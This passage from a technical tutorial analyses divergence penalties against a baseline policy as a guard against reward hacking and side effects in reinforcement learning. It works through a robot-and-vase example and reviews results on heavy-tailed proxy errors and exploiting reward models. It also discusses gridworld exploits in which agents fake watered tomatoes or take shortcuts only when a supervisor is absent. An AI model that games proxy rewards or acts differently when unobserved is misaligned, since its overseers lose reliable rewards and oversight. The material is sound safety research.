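Because D is zero at the baseline, the penalised objective there equals the baseline's return. The best policy must score at least as high on this objective, so its return on the training reward exceeds the baseline's by at least λD. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, apply this to agents that learn from emergency stops. In one task, a supervisor stops a simulated lander when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent that only avoids stops can learn to stay away from the ground. Adding a divergence from a prior policy that partly knows the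 task led the agent to land. They prove that the agent then triggers stops no more often than the prior policy does. A penalty that favours random actions instead is not minimised at the prior policy, and with a large weight it can make stops more frequent.

### Four generating functions

| Divergence | Φ(μ) | D(μ, μ0) | Slope at μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | $\sum\mu^2$ | $\sum(\mu-\mu_0)^2$ | $2(\mu-\mu_0)$ |
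| KL | $\sum\mu\ln\mu$ | $\sum\mu\ln(\mu/\mu_0)$ | $\ln(\mu/\mu_0)$ |
| Chi-squared | $\sum\mu^2/\mu_0$ | $\sum(\mu-\mu_0)^2/\mu_0$ | $2(\mu/\mu_0-1)$ |
| Visit-weighted KL | $\sum\mu\ln\pi$ | $\sum\mu\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ | $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ |

The function Σμ² has gradient 2μ, so the definition of a Bregman divergence gives Σμ² − Σμ0² − 2Σμ0(μ − μ0), which simplifies to the squared distance Σ(μ − μ0)². This divergence is symmetric, unlike the others.

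For KL, the generating function is negative entropy, with slope ln μ + 1. The definition gives Σμ ln(μ/μ0) − Σμ + Σμ0, and the last two terms cancel because both measures sum to 1. KL in the reverse order, (μ0, μ), averages over the controller's time instead of the agent's. The controller spends 0.9% of its time in Broken and *careful* spends none, so this penalty is infinite for *careful*, and the robot would have to break the vase occasionally to keep it finite.

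Chi-squared is a squared distance with each term divided by μ0, the baseline's share of time. It is a Bregman divergence only if μ0 stays fixed during training, because its generating function contains μ0.

Visit-weighted KL is the penalty on action choices from the previous section. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove that negative conditional entropy generates it. Conditional entropy measures how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows the state. To find the slope, as *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2017) does, write

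$$\Phi(\mu)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\ln\mu(s,a)-\sum_s\mu(s)\ln\mu(s)$$

where μ(s) is the total over actions. The partial derivative with respect to μ(s, a) is ln μ(s, a) + 1 from the first sum and −ln μ(s) − 1 from the second, which leaves ln π(a | s). Putting this into the definition gives Σμ ln(π/π0). This is an average of KL divergences between action choices, so it is never negative. Φ therefore lies above all of its tangents, and so it must be convex.

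Penalties other than KL can also be convex in μ. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that any convex penalty on the action probabilities in each state becomes a convex function of μ when averaged over the agent's visits.

### The same penalty as a function of policies

The visit-weighted KL is not a Bregman divergence between policies. As Müller and Cayci (2024) explain in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, a Bregman divergence must be convex in its first argument, and the visit-weighted KL is not convex in the policy. It is not convex because it weights states by the agent's own visits, which change with the agent's action probabilities.

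The robot example shows this. The penalty is 0 for the controller's single equivalent policy and 0.63 for *fast*. Averaging their action probabilities at Home gives a policy that takes the shortcut half the time, waits 45% of the time and enters the Corridor 5% of the time. Its penalty is 0.42, but if the penalty were convex in the policy, it would be at most 0.32, halfway between the two. The penalty is higher because the robot spends 17% of its time at Home under the averaged policy, compared with 10% under *fast*, so its unusual choices there carry more weight. Averaging the two occupancy measures instead gives a penalty of 0.18, which is below the halfway value.

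Optimisation methods that rely on Bregman divergences therefore have to work with μ. Two common training algorithms, trust region policy optimisation and the natural policy gradient, use the visit-weighted KL to limit how far each update moves the policy. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) add a term to the generating function of this KL that becomes infinitely steep at a safety limit. For example, adding −ln(0.02 − μ(Broken)) would make the divergence grow without bound as the robot's time in Broken approached 2%. Their experiments produced fewer violations of the limits with competitive returns. But the designer has to know which event to limit, as with a direct penalty.

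### Total variation and optimal transport

Total variation is convex in μ but has no smooth generating function. Each extra percentage point of time in Broken adds the same penalty, whether the robot already spends 1% or 50% of its time there. This is why the best mixture under total variation took the shortcut in 51% of runs.

Optimal transport also uses a distance between states. It measures the minimum total cost of rearranging one distribution into the other, given a cost for moving a unit of probability between each pair of states. Givchi, Wang and colleagues note in *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2021) that when the cost is itself a distance, the result is the Wasserstein distance. If all distinct states are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

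Suppose that moving the robot by one room counts as 1 and changing the vase's condition counts as 10. The table compares this distance with the others. All of them use state occupancies except the visit-weighted KL, which compares action choices.

| Divergence | Careful, from controller | Fast, from controller | Careful, from no-op | Fast, from no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.38 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 1.62 |
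| KL | 0.47 | 3.97 | infinite | infinite |
| Chi-squared | 0.85 | 89 | infinite | infinite |
| Visit-weighted KL | 0.24 | 0.63 | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Optimal transport | 0.94 | 9.85 | 1.71 | 10.8 |

When the baseline policy is to do nothing, only optimal transport clearly separates the two policies, because the designer specified that a broken vase is far from a whole one. A distance based on a general measure, such as how hard it is to return from one state to another, might supply part of that knowledge.

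### States the baseline never visits

The infinite entries come from dividing by zero. The no-op baseline never leaves Home, so μ0 is zero in every other state, and the ratio μ/μ0 is infinite in any of those states the robot visits. Under KL or chi-squared, a policy that takes one step into the Corridor in one run out of a million gets the same infinite penalty as one that breaks the vase every time. Only *wait* has a finite penalty, and lowering λ doesn't change this because any positive multiple of infinity is infinite.

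A designer could make the KL penalties finite by giving every state a small share of the baseline. With 1% each for Corridor, Goal and Broken, KL is 3.53 for *careful* and 3.82 for *fast*. With a millionth each, the values are 11.8 and 12.1. The size of the penalties therefore depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of share. They also barely distinguish the two policies, because the patched baseline gives Broken the same share as Goal.

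An infinite penalty can also be what the designer wants. If the controller never broke the vase, KL and chi-squared rule out any policy that might break it, at any λ. But they also rule out a safe new route that the controller never took, so they need a reference policy that at least occasionally does everything the agent should be free to do. If the baseline is doing nothing, the designer has to use a divergence that stays finite, and squared distance is the simplest smooth one.

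### Squared distance rewards spreading out

However, penalizing squared distance from the no-op baseline can lead the robot to take the shortcut more often than the safe route, even though the penalty for *fast* alone is larger than for *careful* alone. At λ = 1, the best mixture is about 64% *wait*, 17% *careful* and 19% *fast*.

The extra 0.09 in return for *fast* explains only part of this, and the rest comes from squaring the differences in occupancy. The best mixture of only *wait* and *careful* makes the trip in 27% of runs and spends 22% of its time at Goal. At that mixture, the slope of the penalty, 2(μ − μ0), is 0.44 for Goal and zero for Broken. Dividing a given amount of time between the two states gives a smaller sum of squares than spending it all in one, so the robot can lower its penalty by sometimes ending up beside a broken vase.

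If *fast* and *careful* had equal returns, the robot would still take the shortcut in 16% of runs. It would stop only if the reward in Broken were below about 0.49 per step, half the reward in Goal. So the penalty gives the agent an incentive to break the vase sometimes, even when breaking it lowers the task reward.

Using the controller as the baseline does not fix this. At λ = 1, squared distance raises the share of runs that use *fast* from the controller's 1% to 20%, with a return of 0.72. If the designer weights KL and chi-squared so that the best policy under each earns the same return, *fast* makes up only about 2% of runs. Both divide by the baseline's share of time, so they reward the agent for spreading its time in the baseline's proportions instead of evenly.

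Squared distance also depends on how finely the designer divides the states. Suppose the state records which of a hundred equally likely patterns the shards form. The robot's time in Broken then splits into a hundred small shares, and the squared distance of *fast* from the no-op baseline drops from 1.62 to 0.82, well below the 1.47 for *careful*. The penalty for *fast* shrinks as the number of possible patterns grows. KL and chi-squared from the controller don't change, because the controller's accidents split up in the same way and every ratio stays the same.

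### Heavy-tailed reward errors

KL avoids these problems, but it lets the agent visit rare states often if the reward there is high enough. Neu and colleagues show that the best occupancy measure under a KL penalty is μ0 with each entry multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(A/λ), where A is the advantage, roughly how much better that action turns out than expected. The factor grows exponentially with the reward, so a moderately large error in the reward can make a very rare event common.

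In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyze this for extreme errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and study how that error is distributed under the baseline policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They prove that if the baseline's returns are heavy-tailed, then for any target return and any positive KL budget, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

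The policy in their proof produces an error larger than some huge threshold t with probability 10/t, say, and otherwise behaves like the baseline. This raises the average error by at least about 10, whatever t is. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{10/t}{\Pr(X>t)}\right)$$

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the penalty can be made arbitrarily small. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the penalty stays near 10. The table gives the penalty for a heavy tail, Pr(X > t) = 1/t³, and a light one, Pr(X > t) = e^(−t).

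| Threshold t | How often the agent exceeds it | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Chi-squared, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% of the time | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% of the time | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

When the error in the proxy reward has a heavy tail, the agent's KL divergence from the baseline is very small even though its proxy reward is mostly error. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the baseline cannot earn much more true reward than the baseline does, so nearly all of the apparent improvement is false. Kwa and colleagues add that KL between occupancy measures has the same weakness.

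The results for light tails are more favourable. If the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, its average under the best policy grows without limit as λ shrinks to zero. A heavy tail can do damage even without a KL penalty. Suppose that an agent picks at random among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's, raising the threshold brings the average true reward back to the baseline's level.

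They also tested two open reward models, neural networks that score a language model's responses. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. The evidence from random strings of tokens was ambiguous for one of the reward models. A search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting, since using the best one in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

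The theorem shows only that bad policies with a low KL exist. Training may not find them, and with an ordinary fixed penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL grow large. They worry more about methods that hold KL near a target. An agent at the target can still raise its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, but it must offset the added KL by exploiting less often or letting response quality drop. Once the proxy reward is large, the agent loses much less of it by lowering quality than by exploiting less often. Bounding the reward rules out the case where it grows without limit.

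Bounded rewards can still contain large errors. In the robot's house, with λ = 1 and the controller as the baseline, the robot takes the shortcut in 1.6% of runs under KL and 1.3% under chi-squared. If a mistake in the proxy raises the reward in Broken from 1 to 10 per step, these rates rise to more than 99% under KL and about 6% under chi-squared.

### The case for chi-squared

The KL divergence is the average of ln(μ/μ0) over the agent's own time, and the chi-squared divergence is the average of μ/μ0 − 1. *fast* is in Broken a hundred times as often as the controller, so in that state the quantities being averaged are 4.6 and 99. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the KL penalty as growing linearly with the log-ratio and the chi-squared penalty as growing exponentially.

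The chi-squared divergence, χ², also limits how much the agent's return on a given reward can differ from the baseline's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of that reward over the baseline's visits. If the error has finite variance under the baseline, it cannot produce a large gain when the chi-squared divergence is small, even if it is heavy-tailed.

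Laidlaw and colleagues apply this inequality to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. They first rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline. If their correlation is ρ, subtracting ρ times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². The agent's average of this remainder is therefore at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives

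$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where ΔJ is the agent's return minus the baseline's. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step at Goal and −1 in Broken. Its correlation with the proxy under the controller is 0.93, because the controller is rarely in Broken. The bound guarantees that *careful* improves on the controller's true return by at least 0.26, and the actual improvement is 0.42. For *fast*, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.36, and the actual loss is 1.29.

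KL also gives a guarantee, because it bounds total variation, which in turn bounds the loss of return. But this guarantee depends on the full range of the true reward, including its values in states the baseline almost never visits. The chi-squared bound needs only the spread of the proxy and true rewards under the baseline's behaviour and the correlation between them there.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, come to a similar conclusion about aligning language models using a fixed dataset. They show that KL is too weak to prevent overfitting. Adding a chi-squared penalty, which takes a one-line change to a standard algorithm, gives them guarantees against overoptimisation.

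The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues favour chi-squared less clearly than the theory does. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs for the best occupancy penalty of each type, whether it compared states or state-action pairs.

| Task | Chi-squared | KL | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −1.15 | −1.25 | −2.28 |
| Pandemic | −10.68 | −10.24 | −12.26 |
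| Glucose (thousands) | −47.6 | −48.9 | −72.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.94 | 16.81 | 16.37 |
| Tomato watering | 9.17 | 7.07 | 5.86 |

Chi-squared clearly beats KL only in the tomato gridworld, and KL does slightly better in the pandemic environment. The experimenters also chose each penalty's weight by the true reward it achieved, which a designer could not do. But chi-squared tended to work over a wider range of weights, which may matter more in practice than its best score.

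A drawback of chi-squared is that it depends heavily on the smallest entries of μ0, which are the hardest to estimate. If the designer measured the controller's time in Broken as 0.45% instead of 0.9%, the penalty for *fast* would double from 89 to 179, whereas under KL it would rise only from 3.97 to 4.60. Chi-squared also penalizes good rare states as severely as bad ones. If the controller had found an excellent new route in 1% of runs, an agent that always took it would incur about the same penalty as *fast*.

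Maximising the lower bound may also fail to improve on the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward without visiting anything new, yet no policy raises the bound above zero, so an agent maximising it has no reason to leave the baseline. But for any positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward, there are also environments in which maximising the bound leads to the best policy for the true reward.

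The penalty in the guarantee is the square root of chi-squared, which is convex but not a Bregman divergence. Along a straight line from μ0, both this penalty and the return change in proportion to the distance moved, so the agent either stays at the baseline or goes as far as the polytope allows. With the recommended weight from the theorem, the robot stops waiting and follows *careful* in 97.5% of runs and *fast* in the other 2.5%. Its true return rises from 0.39 to 0.77, but it breaks the vase more than twice as often as the controller did.

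## Setting the weight of the penalty

The right penalty weight λ depends on the units of both the reward and the divergence. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, λ must also grow tenfold to keep the agent's behaviour the same. A range of good weights may exist between those too low to prevent side effects and those so high that they stop the agent from doing its task, but this isn't guaranteed, so it makes sense to check whether any weight works before tuning one.

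### Does any weight work?

Suppose the agent can follow a harmless, useful policy or a harmful one, or stay at the baseline. The returns below are proxy returns, since the agent trains on those. The baseline scores its own return J₀ at every λ, and the harmless policy beats it when J_safe − λD_safe > J₀, which sets an upper limit on λ. The harmless policy beats the harmful one when J_safe − λD_safe > J_harm − λD_harm. If the harmful policy is farther from the baseline, this sets a lower limit, and the workable weights form a window:

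$$\frac{J_{\text{harm}}-J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{harm}}-D_{\text{safe}}}\;<\;\lambda\;<\;\frac{J_{\text{safe}}-J_0}{D_{\text{safe}}}$$

No weight makes the agent prefer a harmless policy to a harmful one that earns at least as much reward and is at least as close to the baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If the most productive reaction gives off a little toxic waste and another gives off a larger mass of harmless waste, the agent chooses the toxic reaction at a low λ and shuts down the plant at a high one.

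In the robot example, *careful* is the harmless policy and *fast* the harmful one. With the existing controller as the baseline and the square root of chi-squared as the penalty, *careful* has a divergence of 0.92 and *fast* 9.43. The lower limit is 0.09/8.51, or about 0.011, and the upper limit is 0.404/0.92, or about 0.44. The other penalties give these limits:

| Baseline and penalty | *Careful* beats *fast* when λ is above | *Careful* beats the baseline when λ is below |
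|---|---|---|
| Controller, square root of chi-squared | 0.011 | 0.44 |
| Controller, chi-squared | 0.001 | 0.47 |
| Controller, KL | 0.026 | 0.86 |
| Controller, total variation | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| No-op, optimal transport | 0.010 | 0.47 |
| No-op, squared distance | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| No-op, total variation | never | 0.90 |

With a no-op baseline and squared distance, *careful* never scores highest of the three policies, because λ would have to be both above 0.62 and below 0.55. The *fast* policy scores highest up to a λ of about 0.556, and *wait* scores highest above that.

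A large enough error in the proxy reward closes the other windows too. With the controller as the baseline, increasing the proxy reward in Broken beyond 1 per step closes the window at about 4.0 under KL, 4.7 under the square root of chi-squared and 24 under chi-squared.

A weight inside the window can still lead to broken vases, because the agent can also mix policies. Under the square root of chi-squared, *careful* beats *fast* at a λ of 0.011, but the best policy is a mixture that takes the shortcut in about 17% of runs. At a λ of 0.02, the share falls to 7%. Total variation also has a window, but its best mixture takes the shortcut in 51% of runs. An empty window is therefore stronger evidence against a penalty than a non-empty window is in its favor.

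### A test in four gridworlds

The gridworld comparison in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tested whether any positive penalty weight λ ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both the baseline and the policy that used the exploit. In each of four environments, the baseline was the policy of an agent trained without the exploit. The experimenters estimated returns and occupancy measures from 1,000 runs per policy.

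The environments contain different kinds of exploit. In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but it gets 5 points each time it presses a cell at the bottom. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut through a cell where it loses reward only if a supervisor is present, which is half the time. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, while the reward for a diamond is 1.

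The experimenters made the agents' choices random to keep the penalties finite. Agents either chose each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value ("soft") or took a random action 5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a workable λ existed.

| Policies and penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
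|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% random, square root of chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 5% random, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The extremes are consistent with the formula for the lower limit. The exploit in Absent Supervisor saves only a few steps, so a small λ is probably enough to make it unattractive. In Rocks and Diamonds, the exploit earns ten times as much reward as the real task, and the λ needed to outweigh that also rules out the real task.

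The results depend a lot on how the experimenters added randomness, which changed the figure for Box Moving from 0 to 60%. The test is lenient because it allows a different λ for each training run, whereas a designer would want a single λ that works reliably across runs. But it is strict because it includes only three policies. A penalised agent might settle on a fourth that improves on the baseline without matching the agent trained on the true reward. So the table shows that a penalty often can't select the best behaviour, but a penalty might still help.

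### Correlated proxies

To calculate the limits of the window, the designer has to know which policy is the harmful one. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a weight from something less specific, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the baseline's own behaviour. Let r̃ be the proxy and r the true reward. Draw states and actions from the baseline's occupancy measure μ0, and let J₀ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of each reward over these draws. The proxy is correlated to degree ρ if

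$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\!\left[\frac{\tilde r-\tilde J_0}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{r-J_0}{\sigma}\right]=\rho>0$$

The task reward and the true reward can differ by any amount in states the baseline never visits, and by a lot in states it rarely visits. In the robot's house they differ only in Broken. Their correlation is 0.93 when the true reward in Broken is −1 per step, and 0.34 when it is −10. If the true reward there is below about −44, the correlation is negative, so the task reward no longer counts as a proxy.

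Write g for the agent's gain in proxy return over the baseline, divided by σ̃, and G for its gain in true return, divided by σ. The chi-squared bound from the previous section is then G ≥ (g − √(1 − ρ²)√χ²)/ρ, and maximising its right-hand side is the same as maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², with

$$\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Here σ̃ gives λ the right units, and √(1 − ρ²) measures how much the designer distrusts the proxy. Turner and colleagues, quoted by Lindner and colleagues, remark that λ loosely expresses how badly specified the designer believes the reward is, and the formula makes this precise. For the controller, σ̃ is 0.49, so a correlation of 0.93 gives a λ of 0.18, which is well inside the window.

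Worse proxies do not guarantee larger gains, despite the factor 1/ρ, because g can never exceed √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues use this limit to show that the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ², or about ρ/2 times √χ² when the correlation is weak. The same limit implies that no policy can beat the baseline once λ reaches σ̃. The useful weights for this penalty therefore all lie between 0 and σ̃, and a designer can estimate σ̃ from records of the baseline policy without knowing the true reward.

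### A tighter bound

The worst-case method of Liu and colleagues gives the bound

$$G\;\ge\;\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The improvement comes from splitting the rescaled true reward into ρ times the rescaled proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The first part rises by exactly ρg, so only the change in the remainder is uncertain. The part of the divergence that already appears as proxy gain, g², cannot affect the remainder, whereas the earlier bound allows all of χ² to reduce the true reward.

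The table applies both bounds to *careful*, converted back into units of true reward.

| True reward per step in Broken | Correlation | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| −10 | 0.34 | −0.15 | −0.13 | 0.50 |

In the second row, where the vase matters more, the suggested λ rises to 0.46, above the window, and the robot does best by keeping the controller's policy. Neither bound guarantees any improvement, although *careful* never breaks the vase and its actual gain is larger. The bounds use only the size of the correlation, so they have to allow for a true reward that disagrees with the proxy at Goal instead of in Broken.

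The tighter bound gives larger guarantees but doesn't extend them to more policies. A little algebra shows that each bound is positive exactly when

$$\rho^2+\frac{g^2}{\chi^2}>1$$

For *careful*, g/√χ² is 0.89, so either bound guarantees an improvement once the correlation exceeds 0.46. For *fast*, the ratio is 0.11, so the correlation would have to exceed 0.994. The two objectives also lead to nearly the same behaviour in this house. At a correlation of 0.93, the best policy takes the shortcut in 2.3% of runs under the tighter bound and 2.5% under the earlier one.

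The two weights differ more in how they respond to the assumed correlation. Dividing the tighter bound by ρ gives a weight of √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which grows about twentyfold as ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The earlier method's weight, σ̃√(1 − ρ²), grows only 2.3-fold. In the tomato-watering gridworld, Liu and colleagues found that the whole range of correlations gave values of λ between 0.02 and 0.05, so a designer who tunes the earlier method by varying the assumed correlation tests only a narrow range of weights.

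Trained agents have not come close to these guarantees. On a scale where the baseline scores 0, the agents that Liu and colleagues trained had a negative worst-case return in all five environments, even though their main method raised the true reward in each. The worst-case return became positive in two environments when they assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the proxy's features and trained agents on that assumption. It became negative again when they allowed the true reward to include features that the proxy lacked.

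### A penalty or a hard limit

Instead of setting a price on divergence, the designer can forbid more than a certain amount of it:

$$\max_\mu\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\tilde r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\mu,\mu_0)\le\varepsilon$$

The two forms are closely related because, as Lindner and colleagues note, λ is the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint. It equals the extra return per unit that a slightly looser limit would allow. When D is convex, the best attainable return rises with ε along a curve that never gets steeper, and a penalised agent's optimum is where the slope falls to λ.

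Every λ thus matches some limit, but a limit may have no matching λ where the curve is straight. Under the square root of chi-squared, the robot keeps the controller's policy when λ is above 0.449 and stops waiting altogether when λ is just below that value. With a limit of 0.45 on the same divergence, it replaces about half of its waiting runs, and no λ makes that policy the only optimum.

The choice matters most when the reward is wrong by an unknown amount. A limit doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, and a limit on chi-squared puts a ceiling on every event. If the baseline spends a share p of its time in some state, the agent can spend at most

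$$p+\sqrt{\varepsilon\,p\,(1-p)}$$

there, whatever the reward says. With ε = 1, the robot's time in Broken stays below 10.4%. Under a fixed penalty, a bigger mistake in the reward buys more time in Broken.

However, to keep time in Broken below 2% for every possible reward, the ceiling ε has to be about 0.014. The robot's proxy return can then rise by only 0.05 over the controller's, compared with 0.40 for *careful*. A higher ceiling also gives the agent no reason to diverge less than the ceiling allows. With ε = 1, the robot can follow *careful* without reaching the ceiling, so it also takes the shortcut in 6.4% of runs for an extra return of 0.006. With a chi-squared penalty and λ = 0.1, the penalty for that extra divergence would be larger than the extra return.

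This suggests combining the two, with a penalty to discourage pointless divergence and a limit in case the reward is badly wrong. The designer then has to choose both the weight of the penalty and the limit.

### Starting strict and loosening

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it. Whether this is safe depends on which policy is first to score higher than the baseline as λ falls. That policy is the one with the most extra return per unit of divergence. With the controller as the baseline and the square root of chi-squared as the penalty, *careful* gains 0.44 per unit and *fast* 0.05, so the useful behaviour appears first. With a no-op baseline and squared distance, *careful* gains 0.549 and *fast* 0.556, so *fast* appears first. If the robot can only follow deterministic policies, it does nothing at a λ of 0.56 and breaks the vase in every run at 0.55.

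The method therefore assumes that disasters take the agent much farther from the baseline than useful work does. If every disastrous plan diverges at least ten times as much as some harmless plan, then as the penalty's weight is lowered, a disastrous plan can outscore the baseline before the harmless one does only by gaining more than ten times as much reward. An agent that seizes a factory to make more of its product might well gain that much.

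Lindner and colleagues object that the range of useful weights may be very small. Lowering λ in fixed steps could then take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, and they say that other common tuning procedures have the same problem. Halving λ is better than subtracting a fixed amount when the range covers several powers of two. Repeated halving lands at least five times in the range from 0.011 to 0.44, for example. But the designer doesn't know the width of the range beforehand, and no step size helps if the range is empty.

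Someone also has to notice when the weight has become too low. At the suggested λ of 0.18, the robot breaks the vase in 2.5% of runs. A designer who watches 20 runs has a 60% chance of seeing no breakage, and might conclude that λ can safely go lower.

### When the correlation is unknown

The formula for λ depends on ρ, which can't be calculated exactly without the true reward. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from a sample. People score some of the states and actions that the baseline visits, and the designer computes the correlation between their scores and the proxy, with a confidence interval. Using the lower end of the interval is the more cautious choice.

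Rare side effects make this unreliable. If people score 100 visits drawn independently from the controller's behaviour, there is a 40% chance that the sample includes no visits to Broken. The scores then agree perfectly with the proxy, so the estimated correlation is 1, the suggested λ is 0 and the robot takes the shortcut every time. A confidence interval doesn't help, because a perfect correlation in the sample leaves no error from which to calculate one. With 500 visits, the chance of missing Broken falls to about 1%. A designer could also include more visits to rare states in the sample and correct for this when averaging.

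When the proxy is a model trained to predict human scores, its prediction error gives a lower bound on its correlation with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error on the baseline's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. If a broken vase is worth −1, the error of the robot's proxy is 14% of the variance, which guarantees a correlation of at least 0.86; the actual correlation is 0.93. The designer has to measure this error on new data that includes the rare states, so the sampling problem remains.

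Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a moderate value when nothing is known about ρ. In their traffic and tomato environments, agents trained with an assumed correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 performed better across a range of possible true correlations than agents trained with 0.9. But their final values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control, so no single default suits every task.

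A poor choice of the assumed correlation can make the agent perform far worse than the baseline. In the tomato gridworld, where the baseline's true reward was about 6, the agent scored between 7.4 and 8.2 when the assumed correlation was between 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.1 and at 0.7 it scored less than 0.2. The failure at 0.1 probably comes from the training, because an exact optimiser could have stayed at the baseline.

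They also outline a method that avoids choosing a single value. For each possible correlation, the designer finds the best worst-case return that any policy could achieve and measures how far a given policy falls short of it. The agent then learns the policy whose largest shortfall, over all correlations, is as small as possible. Liu and colleagues leave this for future work and expect that estimating the occupancy measures will be the main difficulty.

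## Optimising the penalised objective in a small, known environment

When a designer can write down every state, action and transition probability, they can find the best policy by solving a convex programme that maximises the penalised objective over the occupancy measures satisfying the flow constraints. The programme has one unknown per state-action pair and one linear equation per state. Standard software solves such problems, and the division formula turns the solution into a policy.

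In the robot's house, two numbers are enough: the share x of runs that follow *careful* and the share y that follow *fast*. The remaining runs follow *wait*. With squared distance from the no-op baseline and λ = 1, the score to maximise is

$$0.81x+0.9y-0.81(x+y)^2-0.6642x^2-0.81y^2$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives x ≈ 0.168 and y ≈ 0.194. This is the mixture of 64% *wait*, 17% *careful* and 19% *fast* from the discussion of divergences. Its return is 0.311 and its penalty is 0.155, for a score of 0.155.

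With a KL penalty, Givchi and colleagues solve the programme by multiplying each entry of μ0 by exp(r/λ) and finding the attainable occupancy measure with the smallest KL divergence from the result. With the existing controller as the baseline and λ = 1, multiplying and rescaling gives (0.32, 0.03, 0.64, 0.01). No policy has this occupancy, because under any policy the robot spends a ninth as much time in the Corridor as at Goal, and here it would spend only about a twenty-fourth. The nearest attainable measure is (0.33, 0.07, 0.59, 0.01). Givchi and colleagues find such measures with Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto one constraint after another and stores a correction for each. The projection onto the polytope has no formula, so the algorithm has to compute it numerically each time.

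All of this requires a list of the states, and a house with thirty objects, each either whole or broken, has over a billion states. Ordinary reinforcement learning can often find good policies without such a list, so it helps to reduce the penalised problem to a series of ordinary ones.

### Frank–Wolfe, worked by hand

The reduction relies on the penalty being nearly linear close to any given occupancy measure. Its slope there can be subtracted from the task reward like a fixed charge on each state, which gives the adjusted reward. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan and colleagues use this in the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeats four steps:

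1. Compute the occupancy measure of the current mixture of policies.
2. Compute the adjusted reward at that measure.
3. Find the best policy for this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Give the new policy a share of the mixture and shrink the other shares to make room.

For squared distance with λ = 1, the adjusted reward is r − 2(μ − μ0). If the mixture starts as *wait* alone, then μ = μ0, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the adjusted reward equals the task reward. *Fast* earns 0.9 and *careful* earns 0.81, so the algorithm adds *fast* to the mixture.

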